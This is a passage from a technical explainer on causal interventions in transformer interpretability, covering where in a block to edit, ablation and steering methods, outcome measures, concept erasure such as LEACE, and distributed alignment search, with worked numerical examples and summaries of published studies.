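Once an experimenter has a direction or a set of units, they still have to decide where in the block to edit. The same edit can reverse the model's answer at one stage and do nothing at another, because different components can respond to it:

| Stage edited | What can respond to the edit |
|---|---|
| Block input x | This block's attention, its MLP and all later blocks |
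| Attention output, or the residual stream y | This block's MLP and all later blocks |
| MLP input only | This block's MLP, and later blocks only through that MLP's output |
| MLP output, or the block output z | All later blocks |

The attention output and y share a row because adding a vector to either gives the same sum. However, replacing all of y with its value from another input also swaps everything that earlier blocks added to the stream, while replacing the attention output swaps only what this sublayer added. The MLP output and z differ in the same way.

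### Two edits that differ by d

Suppose the experimenter wants to add a vector d. Adding it to the residual stream after attention changes the block output to

z₁ = y + d + MLP(LN(y + d))

Adding it only to the copy that the MLP reads gives

z₂ = y + MLP(LN(y + d))

The MLP produces the same output in both cases, so z₁ − z₂ = d. After the residual-stream edit, later layers can read d directly from the stream. After the MLP-input edit, they receive only the MLP's response to d. Adding d to the MLP output gives y + d + MLP(LN(y)), so later layers can read d directly but don't receive the MLP's response to it. At the block output, the change caused by the residual-stream edit is exactly the sum of the changes caused by the other two edits. The three edits' effects on the model's answer need not add up this way, because later layers aren't linear.

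This example has two coordinates and no normalisation. The first coordinate is 2 for a plural subject and −2 for a singular one. The MLP has one neuron, which applies ReLU to the first coordinate and writes the result to the second. The input has a plural subject, so y = (2, 0), and the edit is d = (−4, 0). The model answers "are" if its final score is positive and "is" if it is negative. The last two columns are for two possible versions of the later layers.

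| Edit | Block output | Score 2z₁ + z₂ | Score z₂ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 2) | 6, "are" | 1, "are" |
| Residual stream | (−2, 0) | −4, "is" | −1, "is" |
| MLP input only | (2, 0) | 4, "are" | −1, "is" |
| MLP output | (−2, 2) | −2, "is" | 1, "are" |

(In the column headings, z₁ and z₂ are the two coordinates of the block output.)

In the first version, the later layers read the subject's number from the residual stream, so editing only the MLP input leaves the answer at "are". An experimenter who tried only this edit might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the number. In the second version, the number affects the answer only through the MLP, so adding d to the MLP's output doesn't change the answer.

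Editing the MLP input can also have an effect when editing the residual stream has none. Suppose the MLP erases the first coordinate by writing its negative. That coordinate of the block output is normally 2 − 2 = 0, and after the residual-stream edit it is −2 + 2 = 0. But if only the MLP's copy is edited, it is 2 + 2 = 4. The stream and the MLP input now represent the subject differently, which can't happen in an ordinary run, and the later layers receive a value that may never have occurred in training.

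It is easy to make one of these edits while intending the other, and notation can hide the difference. For example, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for finding and changing the causes of model behaviour, leaves out normalisation and uses the same symbol for the residual stream after attention and the MLP's input. You can check which edit you made by subtracting the edited run's MLP output from its block output. The result is y if the edit reached only the MLP, and y + d if it also reached the stream.

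### What normalisation does to an edit

Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root mean square (RMS) and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. If we ignore the constants, y = (1, 7) has an RMS of 5, so the MLP receives (0.2, 1.4). Adding 6 to the first coordinate of y gives (7, 7), and the MLP receives (1, 1). The first coordinate of the MLP's input has risen by 0.8 instead of 6, and the second has fallen by 0.4 even though the edit changed only the first coordinate of y.

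The same edit has less effect on a larger vector. If y is (10, 70), adding 6 to the first coordinate raises its normalised value only from 0.2 to 0.32. An edit of fixed size can therefore seem to work at some layers and fail at others just because the stream's size differs between them. Scaling the edit to the length of the activation at each layer makes comparisons between layers fairer.

Very large edits also cause normalisation to shrink the other coordinates almost to zero. For example, adding 600 to the first coordinate of (1, 7) gives a normalised vector of (1.41, 0.02). The MLP's output may then change because it has lost other information it needs.

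The experimenter can avoid this rescaling by editing LN(y) after normalisation, which leaves the other coordinates unchanged. But the edited vector may then have an RMS that normalisation would never produce. The experimenter also can't take a probe direction from one side of the normalisation and use it unchanged on the other, because the learned constants stretch some coordinates more than others. In models with standard layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean, adding the same number to every coordinate of y doesn't change the MLP's input.

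### When attention and the MLP run in parallel

In a parallel block, such as those of the Pythia models and GPT-J, the output is

z = x + Attn(LN(x)) + MLP(LN(x))

Editing x changes the input to both sublayers, and attention at later positions can read the change too. This edit therefore differs from an edit to the MLP's copy of x alone by d plus the change in the attention output. To get a difference of exactly d, the experimenter has to hold the attention output at its original value.

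Parallel blocks also affect how to interpret a sweep over layers. If attention in block 10 brings a concept to a token, the MLP in block 10 can use it in a sequential model, but in a parallel model no MLP can use it until block 11.

### Editing a single connection

Because the residual stream is a sum, an experimenter can change one component's contribution for one reader. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, give the formula for an earlier component A and a later component B. If x is B's input before normalisation, they replace it with

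x − A(original) + A(intervention)

where A(original) is A's output on the current prompt and A(intervention) is its output on another prompt. If x = (3, 4), A(original) = (2, 1) and A(intervention) = (−1, 2), then B receives (0, 5), which it normalises as usual. This is the input-only edit with d = A(intervention) − A(original). Every other component still receives A's original output.

The result is the direct effect of A on B. Replacing A's output in the stream itself gives the total effect, which includes A's influence through the components in between. These effects can differ greatly. Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, chooses the letter of the correct answer in multiple-choice questions. They identified 45 attention heads and MLPs that accounted for 80% of the positive direct effects on the logits. The two components with the largest direct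 effects had much smaller total effects, which the researchers could not fully explain. A head in layer 24 had an unusually large total effect, most of it indirect. It moves information to the final token, where later heads use it to find the right letter.

If the final RMS is held fixed, the logits are a sum of contributions, one from each component, so a single run is enough to estimate every component's direct effect on the logits. This approximation works because changing one component usually makes little difference to the final RMS. It can be inaccurate if the experimenter sets components in the last few layers to zero, since those components contribute most of the final RMS.

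### Sweeps over layers and token positions

A sweep repeats the same edit at every layer and token position and records the effects in a grid. How to interpret the grid depends on which stage was edited. Editing the residual stream at a token can have a large effect over many layers, from the point where the information arrives until attention has copied it elsewhere. Editing the MLP input has a large effect only at layers whose MLP uses the information. Running both sweeps can therefore distinguish layers that use a concept from layers that only pass it on.

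The best-known sweep is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used to look for facts in GPT-2 XL. It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record all the activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject ("The Space Needle"), so that the model usually no longer predicts "Seattle".
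3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one activation to its value from the first run, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Attention was more important at the last token of the prompt.

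Meng and colleagues then separated the path through the MLPs from the direct path. They again restored the residual stream at one layer, but held the MLP outputs at that token to their values from the noisy run. Restoring the lowest layers now had almost no effect, while restoring higher layers worked about as well as before. The early activations therefore matter because they feed into the MLPs in the middle layers. Holding the attention outputs fixed made no similar difference. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) repeats the experiment on GPT-J and also finds that fixing attention at the last subject token leaves the results unchanged, although restoring the earliest attention outputs at that token has a strong effect.

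They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention then copies the result to the end of the prompt. To test this, they changed the weights of a single MLP, using a method they called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Let k be the activation of the MLP's hidden layer at the last token of the subject, and v an MLP output that makes the model predict a new answer, such as "Paris". ROME replaces W_out with

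W_out + (v − W_out k)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / [(C⁻¹k)ᵀk]

Multiplying this matrix by k gives exactly v. The matrix C describes how hidden-layer activations vary on ordinary text, and using it limits the edit's effect on other inputs. The edits worked, and for a time this looked like good evidence that tracing had found where the facts were stored.

### Traced location and successful edits

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether ROME works best at the layers where tracing locates a fact, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, then used ROME to change each one separately at each of nine layers. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible increase.

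The correlation between the tracing effect and this score was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing had placed many facts outside the layers that people normally edit, but editing the normal layers still changed those facts.

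The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. The high figure for layer choice probably comes mostly from failures at the last layer. The high scores are also a problem for the original argument, because if an edit succeeds at almost any layer, its success at the traced layer can't confirm that the fact was stored there.

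Hase and colleagues also tried versions of the editing task that more closely resemble tracing. In one, they kept the noise on the subject and edited the weights to make the model give the correct answer again. Tracing predicted editing success better in this version, but always editing an early or middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

One possible explanation is that tracing measures which activations carry a fact when the model recalls it, while ROME searches for an MLP output that later layers will turn into a new answer. Such an output may exist even at layers that contribute nothing to the original recall. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well.

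The tracing results are also less precise than a single peak suggests. Hase and colleagues note that in practice tracing restores several neighbouring layers at once, often five or ten. With a window of ten, a peak at layer 15 means that some combination of the ten layers around it matters.

### The most readable layer and the best layer to edit

Experimenters often edit the layer where their probe is most accurate. Several studies from 2026 found that this can be a bad choice.

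Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, compared the best layer for reading an emotion with the best layer for steering it, in three models that accept text, audio and images. At every layer, they trained probes for emotions and also added an emotion's direction to the residual stream, scaled to 12% of the activation's length. A separate classifier then rated the emotion in the model's text.

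| Model | Layers | Best for the probe | Best for the edit | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

In Qwen, adding the direction for joy at layer 27 raised the classifier's probability of joy by 0.02, the same as adding a random direction. The paper's headline figure, a 26-fold advantage for editing the middle layers, compares editing four layers together with editing one. Editing layer 18 alone raised the probability by 0.15, about seven times as much as editing layer 27, but the confidence interval for that result just includes zero.

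Two details also make the gap in Qwen less surprising. Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 27 is the last, and no later block can process an edit made there. Qwen's probe accuracy also measures how well probes trained on audio or images transfer to text, which could peak at a different layer from ordinary accuracy on text. In MiniCPM, adding the joy direction at four layers had no clear effect, so it is doubtful that the best single layer means much in that model.

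Wang and colleagues conclude that the best layers for editing lie in a stable band, between 48% and 74% of the way through the network, but three models are too few to establish this. The correlations in the table show that layers with better probes tended to be better for editing, so probe accuracy is still a rough guide, though it doesn't identify the best layer.

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, reports a clearer failure of probes. In Gemma-2-2B, a logistic probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, but adding the difference-of-means direction at early layers had no effect on the answer. The logit lens was a better guide. It applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. On tasks such as arithmetic and completing sequences, the logit lens never gave the right answer in the first 16 layers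 and began to do so between layers 18 and 24. Steering at the layer where it was most accurate gave at least 99.7% of the best possible effect on four of five tasks. On the fifth, geography, that layer was 25, where steering had 0.1% of the effect available at layer 22.

The studies measured different outcomes, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the idea that late edits come too late. Billa measured the probability of a single next token. A vector added near the end of the network reaches the output almost directly, through the direct path from the derivation of z₁ and z₂, with hardly any computation left to respond to it. It can therefore raise the token's probability just by pointing towards that token. This shows that the direction can produce the answer, but not that the model uses the concept to work the answer out. Wang and colleagues rated up to 80 tokens of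 generated text, where making one particular word more probable is less likely to be enough.

An edit at an early or middle layer may fail because its effect doesn't last through later layers. In *Stories in Space* (2026), editing one layer along a probe's direction for happiness didn't change the model's behaviour, even though probes at that layer were close to their most accurate. Probes at later layers detected the edit at first, but the effect disappeared within a few layers. Editing a range of layers made the effect persist to the output.

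The paper attributes the disappearance to self-repair. The model could also be bringing in the same information again from other tokens, as with Ferry and colleagues' edits to single cells. Or the edit might still be in the stream, along a direction that the later probes no longer read. Whatever the cause, a sweep that edits one layer at a time can miss a concept that the model uses. Wang and colleagues found something similar when they edited pairs of layers. For joy, 8 of the 12 pairs had a larger effect than the sum of the two layers' separate effects.

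### Concepts that form over several layers

The direction that represents a concept may change with depth. James Henry, an independent researcher, has studied this in a series of preprints. In *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), he measures the distance between the average activations with and without a concept, divided by the spread within each group. This separation often peaks at several layers, so there may be no single layer where the concept is located.

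*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) divided the layers into regions around these peaks and compared the difference-of-means directions at the start and end of each region. Across 17 concepts and 29 models, the average cosine similarity was 0.285, so the direction had usually rotated substantially. Two estimates from separate halves of the data at the same layer had a similarity of about 0.97. However, the paper measured that baseline at the peak, where the estimate is most reliable. The directions at the start of a region are noisier, so some of the apparent rotation could be noise.

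Henry then removed the concept's direction either at the peaks or just after the regions ended, and measured how much separation remained at the final layer. The later edit left less separation in 341 of 493 model-concept pairs (69%). For negation in GPT-2 XL, 59% of the separation remained after removing the direction at the peak, compared with 31% after removing it later.

A further control undermines this apparent evidence for waiting until the direction settles. When Henry compared these layers with others at a similar depth, these layers did better in only 53% of cases, which is no better than chance. Later edits probably did better because the model had fewer layers left in which to rebuild the concept. His blog post about the work, *Causally Active, Not Decorative* (2026), presents the later layer as the concept's "address" and doesn't mention this control.

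The outcome in these experiments is also the separation of activations, not the model's answers, so they can't show which layer is best for changing behaviour. The results didn't support his prediction that the middle of a region would be the best place to remove a concept. In the Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT models, the choice of layer after the region made little difference to how much of the concept the edit removed.

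There are other reasons not to rely heavily on these results. They come from one person, and the papers share data and code, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The second versions of the papers withdraw several claims made in the first, and about 72% of the pairs for one concept originally had their labels reversed. In September 2026, a third paper meant to validate the other two was on hold with the moderators of a preprint server. Henry reports these problems openly, including that none of his seven predictions was confirmed without qualification. The rotation is at least a good reason to fit a new direction at every layer of a sweep instead of using one direction throughout the network.

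### Removing a nonlinearity before probing

An experimenter can also change the network to make a concept easier to read. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) observe in *How are linear representations learned?* that a probe transfers well only if the concept changes the activations in the same direction in different contexts. They prove that in certain idealised, infinitely wide networks, the function g in the hidden layer can't make these directions more alike and generally makes them less alike.

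For example, suppose that before ReLU, the concept changes the hidden layer from (−1, −1) to (1, 1) in one context and from (1, −3) to (3, −1) in another. The change is (2, 2) both times. After ReLU, it is (1, 1) in the first context and (2, 0) in the second, so the cosine similarity between the two changes falls from 1 to 0.71. A probe fitted in the first context therefore points 45 degrees away from the concept's direction in the second.

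They therefore replaced GELU, the nonlinearity in the MLP just before the activations they wanted to probe, with the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. They then ran the model again and fitted the probe to the new activations. In Gemma 4 E2B, they tested 18 concepts, each a relation between two languages, such as English and Spanish, with 80 word pairs per concept. The directions became more alike for all 18 concepts. Probes transferred better or equally well for 17 of them, but the average gain in accuracy was only about one percentage point.

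The gain is small, and the probe reads activations that the original model never computes. Yang and colleagues suggest that the method could also produce better steering directions, but their experiment on Gemma measured only the similarity of the directions and the accuracy of the probes.

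## Choosing the edit and measuring its effect

After choosing a stage, experimenters must decide what to replace the original activation with and which change in the output to count as a result. Some edits require more assumptions than others. Setting a unit to zero requires no theory of what the unit encodes, but distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a subspace from the outcomes of swaps, requires a hypothesis about the steps of the model's computation.

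### The edits applied to one vector

Let h = (3, 4) be the activation and v = (1, 0) the direction to test. The first unit averages 1 over the dataset and equals 2 on a randomly chosen input. A source input, chosen because its label differs, has activation s = (−2, 1).

| Edit | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | h₁ ← 0 | (0, 4) |
| Mean ablation | h₁ ← average of h₁ | (1, 4) |
| Resampled ablation | h₁ ← its value on a random input | (2, 4) |
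| Removal of a direction | h − (h · v)v | (0, 4) |
| Steering, with strength α = 2 | h + αv | (5, 4) |
| Swap of one coordinate | h + [(s − h) · v]v | (−2, 4) |
| Swap of a learned subspace | h + AᵀA(s − h) | (−1.64, 0.52) |

The rows of A are the directions DAS has learned, each of length one and at right angles to the others. The example has a single row, (0.8, 0.6). Removing v gives the same result as zero ablation here only because v lies along a unit. Removing (0.8, 0.6) instead would give (−0.84, 1.12).

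Zero ablation sets a unit to zero to represent the absence of information. If the unit normally stays between 9 and 11, zero is far outside anything the later layers receive, and the output may change for that reason alone. Mean ablation uses a less extreme value, but that value may also never occur naturally, as when a unit is 3 for plural subjects and −2 for singular ones and its mean is 0.5. Resampling always uses a value the unit takes on another input. However, if half of the randomly chosen inputs have the same label as the original, half of the edits leave the concept unchanged, and the average effect is too small. Choosing only inputs with a different label solves this.

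In *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of replacement value for finding circuits, the subsets of components and connections that carry out a task. In one task, GPT-2 Small had to complete a sentence that mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave an apple to". They measured the average gap between the full model's behaviour and that of circuits found with a gradient-based search. The gap was 0.03 when the search used values from a matched input, 0.29 when it used means, and 0.30 when it used constants trained to do as little damage as possible. However, the test itself used values from matched inputs, which favours the first method. In a network built to contain a known circuit, matched inputs did slightly worse than the other two at identifying the right connections (an AUC of 0.73, against 0.78 and 0.77).

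Ablation and removal test whether the model depends on a representation. If its answers get worse, and an equally large random removal doesn't affect them, the model was relying on something at that location, but this test can't identify what. Steering tests whether a direction can produce a behaviour, though it may do so in a way that never happens in normal use. The best test of what a representation means is to swap it for another and compare the outcome with a prediction made beforehand.

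Even a successful edit supports only a limited claim. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. An edit that makes a model refuse more often shows that intervening at that location changes refusal on the tested prompts, but not that the experimenter has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the edit would work against new jailbreaks.

### Outcome measures

Suppose a model chooses between "are" and "is", and the experimenter predicts that an edit will make it answer "is". The edit lowers the logit for "are" from 4 to 2 and leaves the logit for "is" at 1.

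| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | logit of "are" minus logit of "is" | falls from 3 to 1 |
| Flip rate | share of examples whose answer changes | 0, because the answer is still "are" |
| Intervention loss | −log p("is") | falls from 3.05 to 1.31 |
| Total variation distance | half the sum of the absolute changes in probability | 0.22 |
| KL divergence | Σ p log(p/q), with p before the edit and q after it | 0.17 |

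The flip rate misses this partial effect, so the logit difference is worth reporting as well. But the logit difference covers only the two tokens it compares. If an edit lowers both logits by 10, the difference stays the same, although the model may now answer with an unrelated word. Total variation distance and KL divergence, computed over the whole vocabulary, detect such damage but don't show whether the edit had the predicted effect. Reporting one measure of each kind therefore makes sense.

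After a swap, the experimenter should count a flip only if the model's output changes to the predicted answer. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the output matches the prediction exactly. For numerical targets, the intervention loss can be a squared error, as in Emneby and colleagues' experiment on years of birth.

If the model writes freely, one token isn't enough to show whether the edit worked. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, measure how often the intended topic appears in the text. They separately use a language model to rate the text's coherence, meaning its grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. The correlation between these ratings and human ratings ranged from 0.71 to 0.94, depending on which model had written the text.

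### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) was the first influential attempt to turn probes into a test of whether a model uses a property. It removed a grammatical property from BERT's activations just before the word-prediction layer, using iterative nullspace projection (the loop that Ferry and colleagues later adapted to build their basis), and measured how well BERT could still predict words. One control removed the same number of random directions. A second control gave the model the correct labels back as extra coordinates and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovered in this second control, the missing property could account for the damage.

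Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly. This figure is so high because BERT could see the words it was predicting.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
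| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes detected phrase boundaries well, but removing that information did no damage. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage from removal (0.085). But six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, and the number of directions removed ranged from 22 to 738 out of 768.

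The controls also exposed weaknesses. Restoring the labels brought accuracy to 97.3% for coarse part of speech but only to 73.8% for dependency labels, so removing the dependency labels had also destroyed other information. When Elazar and colleagues masked the words, as in BERT's training, removing either dependency labels or random directions lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 4.7%.

### Erasing a concept with a smaller change

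The method *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, needs no loop. It relies on a theorem: no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if, and only if, every class has the same mean activation. LEACE makes the means equal with the smallest possible average change. For a concept with two values, its formula reduces to

h − δ [(Σ⁻¹δ) · (h − μ)] / [δ · Σ⁻¹δ]

where δ is the difference between the class means, μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This combines two probes. The edit measures the concept along Σ⁻¹δ, the direction of the unpenalised probe, and subtracts it along δ, the difference of means.

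In Haufe and colleagues' example, the first unit contains a signal plus noise and the second contains only the same noise, so h = (3, 4) means a noise of 4 and a signal of −1. Removing the direction (1, 0) gives (0, 4), which erases both the signal and the noise from the first unit. LEACE gives (4, 4), which removes the signal and keeps the noise. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two edits give the same result if the activations have a mean of zero and their coordinates are uncorrelated with a variance of one. Real activations rarely meet these conditions.

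The choice of method can change at which layer a concept seems to matter most. *LEACE* repeated amnesic probing for part of speech in BERT, one layer at a time. The loop reduced the rank of the activations by 360 and had its largest effect at layer 6, while the LEACE method reduced the rank by 17 and had its largest effect at layer 11.

The choice of edit can also change the size of the effect. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues compared LEACE with mean projection, their method based on differences between class averages. When they removed fine-grained part of speech, word accuracy fell from 94% to 71% with LEACE and to 65% with mean projection, while random removals of the same size had almost no effect. Both methods removed 45 directions and left probes about equally inaccurate, so some of the extra damage from mean projection is probably a side effect.

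LEACE changes activations so little that an experimenter can apply it at every layer, which *LEACE* calls concept scrubbing. The edits have to be fitted in layer order, each on activations that the earlier edits have changed. Scrubbing part of speech from LLaMA-7B raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces of the same rank left it at 0.69. In Pythia-12B, scrubbing raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20. Predicting tokens from their frequencies alone would give 2.66, so the scrubbed model did worse than one that ignores context. Losing part of speech can't easily explain that, and some of the increase probably comes from activations unlike any that occurred in training.

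Equalizing the two class means also leaves some information behind. A nonlinear classifier may still find the concept, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can rank examples better than chance. Suppose that when the concept is present, a score is −1 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3, and that when the concept is absent, the score is always 0. Both means are 0, but reversing the score's sign gives an AUC of 0.67. The paper also distinguishes equal means over the whole dataset from equal means among examples with the same task label. LEACE doesn't guarantee the latter.

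### Complete for the concept, selective against others

An edit to the number of a subject should change its number completely and nothing else. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, turned these two demands into scores. They trained validation probes on separate data and applied them to the edited activations. (Their "selectivity" is a property of an edit and has nothing to do with Hewitt and Liang's measure for probes.)

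Suppose an edit is meant to turn a singular subject into a plural one, and the validation probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9. The total variation distance from the goal of 1 is 0.1, so **completeness** is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The same edit changes the output of a probe for a nearby noun's number from 0.8 to 0.6. This is a distance of 0.2, and the largest possible distance is 0.8, so **selectivity** is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. **Reliability** is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, 0.82. It is low whenever either score is low, so an edit that does nothing has low reliability even though it is perfectly selective.

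For removals, the goal is a probe that gives every value the same probability, and completeness is rescaled so that it still runs from 0 to 1. Canby and colleagues tested both kinds of edit on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door". These are the results for the final layer, at each method's most reliable setting:

| Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
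| AlterRep: linear, sets a new value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM: nonlinear, sets a new value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Nullspace projection: linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE: linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep and nullspace projection used the same classifiers. Nullspace projection projects the activation onto the classifiers' boundaries, while AlterRep moves it to the other side of them. In layers 1 to 9, nonlinear edits were more reliable than AlterRep. The more reliable edits also tended to do more damage to BERT's choice of verb.

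Canby and colleagues conclude that removal may not be an effective approach to causal probing. They also give a reason to be cautious about their own scores. No English sentence has a subject without a number, so the validation probes' training data had no example of what a removal tries to produce. The completeness formula can also give a low score to a removal that worked. If a probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.95 for half of the edited activations and 0.05 for the rest, regardless of the true number, the edit has removed all the information the probe could use. Yet completeness would be 0.1, because each prediction is far from 0.5. Scores for edits that set a new value don't have this flaw, and comparing those edits with each other is safer. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) makes this comparison on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, and reports perfect completeness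 for its own method.

### Learning a subspace from the outcomes of swaps

All of these edits start from a direction found by other means. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the direction from the swaps themselves. The experimenter writes down a simple algorithm that the network might implement, picks one of the algorithm's intermediate variables, and works out the correct answer for each pair of base and source inputs when that variable is swapped. DAS then adjusts A by gradient descent so that swaps in the network produce these answers, keeping the network's weights fixed.

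The difference from a probe is in what each one minimises:

Probe: −Σ log p_probe(label | h)

DAS: −Σ log p_network(predicted answer | h + AᵀA(s − h))

A probe's loss doesn't depend on anything the network computes after the chosen stage. In the toy network with output weights 0, 1 and 0, swapping the first hidden value can't lower the DAS loss, even though a probe reads i + j from it perfectly. Emneby and colleagues found that strongly penalised ridge probes came close to the DAS direction without DAS training, but they chose the penalty by its intervention loss.

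Geiger and colleagues illustrate DAS with a network that computes "p and q" for inputs of 0 or 1. The network rotates the input (p, q) by 20 degrees, adds the two resulting values, and answers "true" if the sum exceeds 1.8. The base input (0, 1) gives unit values of (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). If the first unit held p, replacing its base value with its source value would make the answer true. But this gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to only 1.54. If the coordinates are rotated back by 20 degrees, the first one is exactly p. Swapping that coordinate instead gives unit values of (0.60, 1.28), which sum to 1.88, so the answer becomes true. The network therefore has a separate variable for p, along a direction that combines both units.

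In one test of distributed alignment search (DAS), a small network was trained to judge whether two pairs of objects match, with both pairs equal or both unequal, written as (w = x) = (y = z). When DAS was used to locate the network's representations of w = x and y = z, swapping in their values from other inputs gave the predicted answer up to 100% of the time. Searching through groups of units gave the predicted answer at most 60% of the time, and chance is about 50%.

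A subspace can reach perfect accuracy without representing the concept it seems to represent. In a BERT model trained to judge entailment, DAS found a subspace that seemed to hold the relation between two words, such as whether "dog" entails "mammal", again with 100% accuracy. But Geiger and colleagues were able to split this subspace into one part for each word's identity, with 97% or 98% accuracy, so it stored the two words separately rather than the relation between them. They could not split the equality network's subspace in the same way, which is evidence that the network does represent equality.

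These scores come from the data used to train A, so they may be too high. DAS can also score above chance on a network that has learned nothing. This happened in untrained networks whose hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, but not in small ones. A good DAS score therefore needs to be compared with the score from the same search on a randomly initialised copy. Swaps in a trained network can also mislead.

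The experimenter also has to choose how many directions A contains. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces this manual search with a trained mask that sets that number.

### Subspaces from behavioural programs

DAS requires the experimenter to write an algorithm for the task before studying the model, and for many tasks nobody can. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, November 2026) points out that DAS uses only the algorithm's answers, not its intermediate steps. In the paper's method, the experimenter instead writes a shorter "semantic program" that specifies the answers a variable can produce and a rule for how a swap should change them.

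For example, suppose the base question is multiple-choice, with options labelled X, C, P and A, and the second is correct. The source question has the labels K, B, Q and D, and its fourth option is correct. If a subspace holds the position of the correct option, replacing its value in the base run with its value from the source run should make the model answer "A", the base question's fourth label. If the subspace holds the answer token, the model should answer "D".

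The program lists each question's labels in order and sets the source's distribution over positions as the target for the base. This distribution comes from the model's output probabilities. Suppose the model gives "C", the second label listed, a probability of 0.70 and the other three labels 0.05 each. Dividing by their total, 0.85, gives (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06), which Muratore and Mathis call the model's reading. They train the subspace so that the base's reading after a swap matches the source's reading. The training target doesn't use the correct answers, and the prompts can be paired at random.

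On multiple-choice and addition tasks, the method did about as well as DAS when both had the same data and training budget. DAS's curated pairs helped mostly because their source prompts were varied. In one test on Gemma-2-2B, reshuffling which source was paired with which base lowered accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, while drawing sources from a smaller pool lowered it by 5.6 points.

Training the subspace on the model's own answers matters most where the model is wrong, because the swap is meant to transfer what the model has computed. On school science questions, Muratore and Mathis looked at the 111 test pairs whose source question Gemma answered incorrectly. The edited base run gave the source's wrong answer in 85.9% of these pairs when the subspace was trained on the model's full distribution, 79.3% when it was trained on the model's top answer alone, and 72.1% when it was trained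 on the correct answers.

They also trained a controller that sets the position to any requested value without a source prompt. Combined with a subspace trained for both purposes, it worked for 94.8% of requests, compared with 81.7% for the same type of controller attached to a DAS subspace. For the carry in addition, the controller worked for only 63.7% of requests, where guessing would give 50%.

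For some variables, the semantic program saves less work than it seems to. Listing the two possible sums with and without a carry, for example, requires solving the addition first. The method also did worse than DAS on a task about the attributes of entities, where the model's distribution over the listed answers was diffuse. Whether a swap succeeds may also depend on the context. When the base question had digits as labels, the model's answer after the swap followed the source in fewer than half of the pairs, although the model answered 95% of such questions correctly. The model evidently used more than the position subspace for these questions.

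### Benchmark comparisons

Mueller and colleagues also compared methods for locating a variable. Each method identifies a set of features at some layer and token, and is scored by its interchange intervention accuracy. Some methods learn a mask that selects the best units, principal components or sparse autoencoder features, whereas DAS learns new directions. The table gives the average over layers, with the best layer in brackets, and includes the results that Muratore and Mathis added for random subspaces and their own method.

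| Features swapped | Answer position, simple questions (Gemma-2-2B) | Answer position, science questions (Gemma-2-2B) | Carry (Llama-3.1-8B) | Carry (Gemma-2-2B) |
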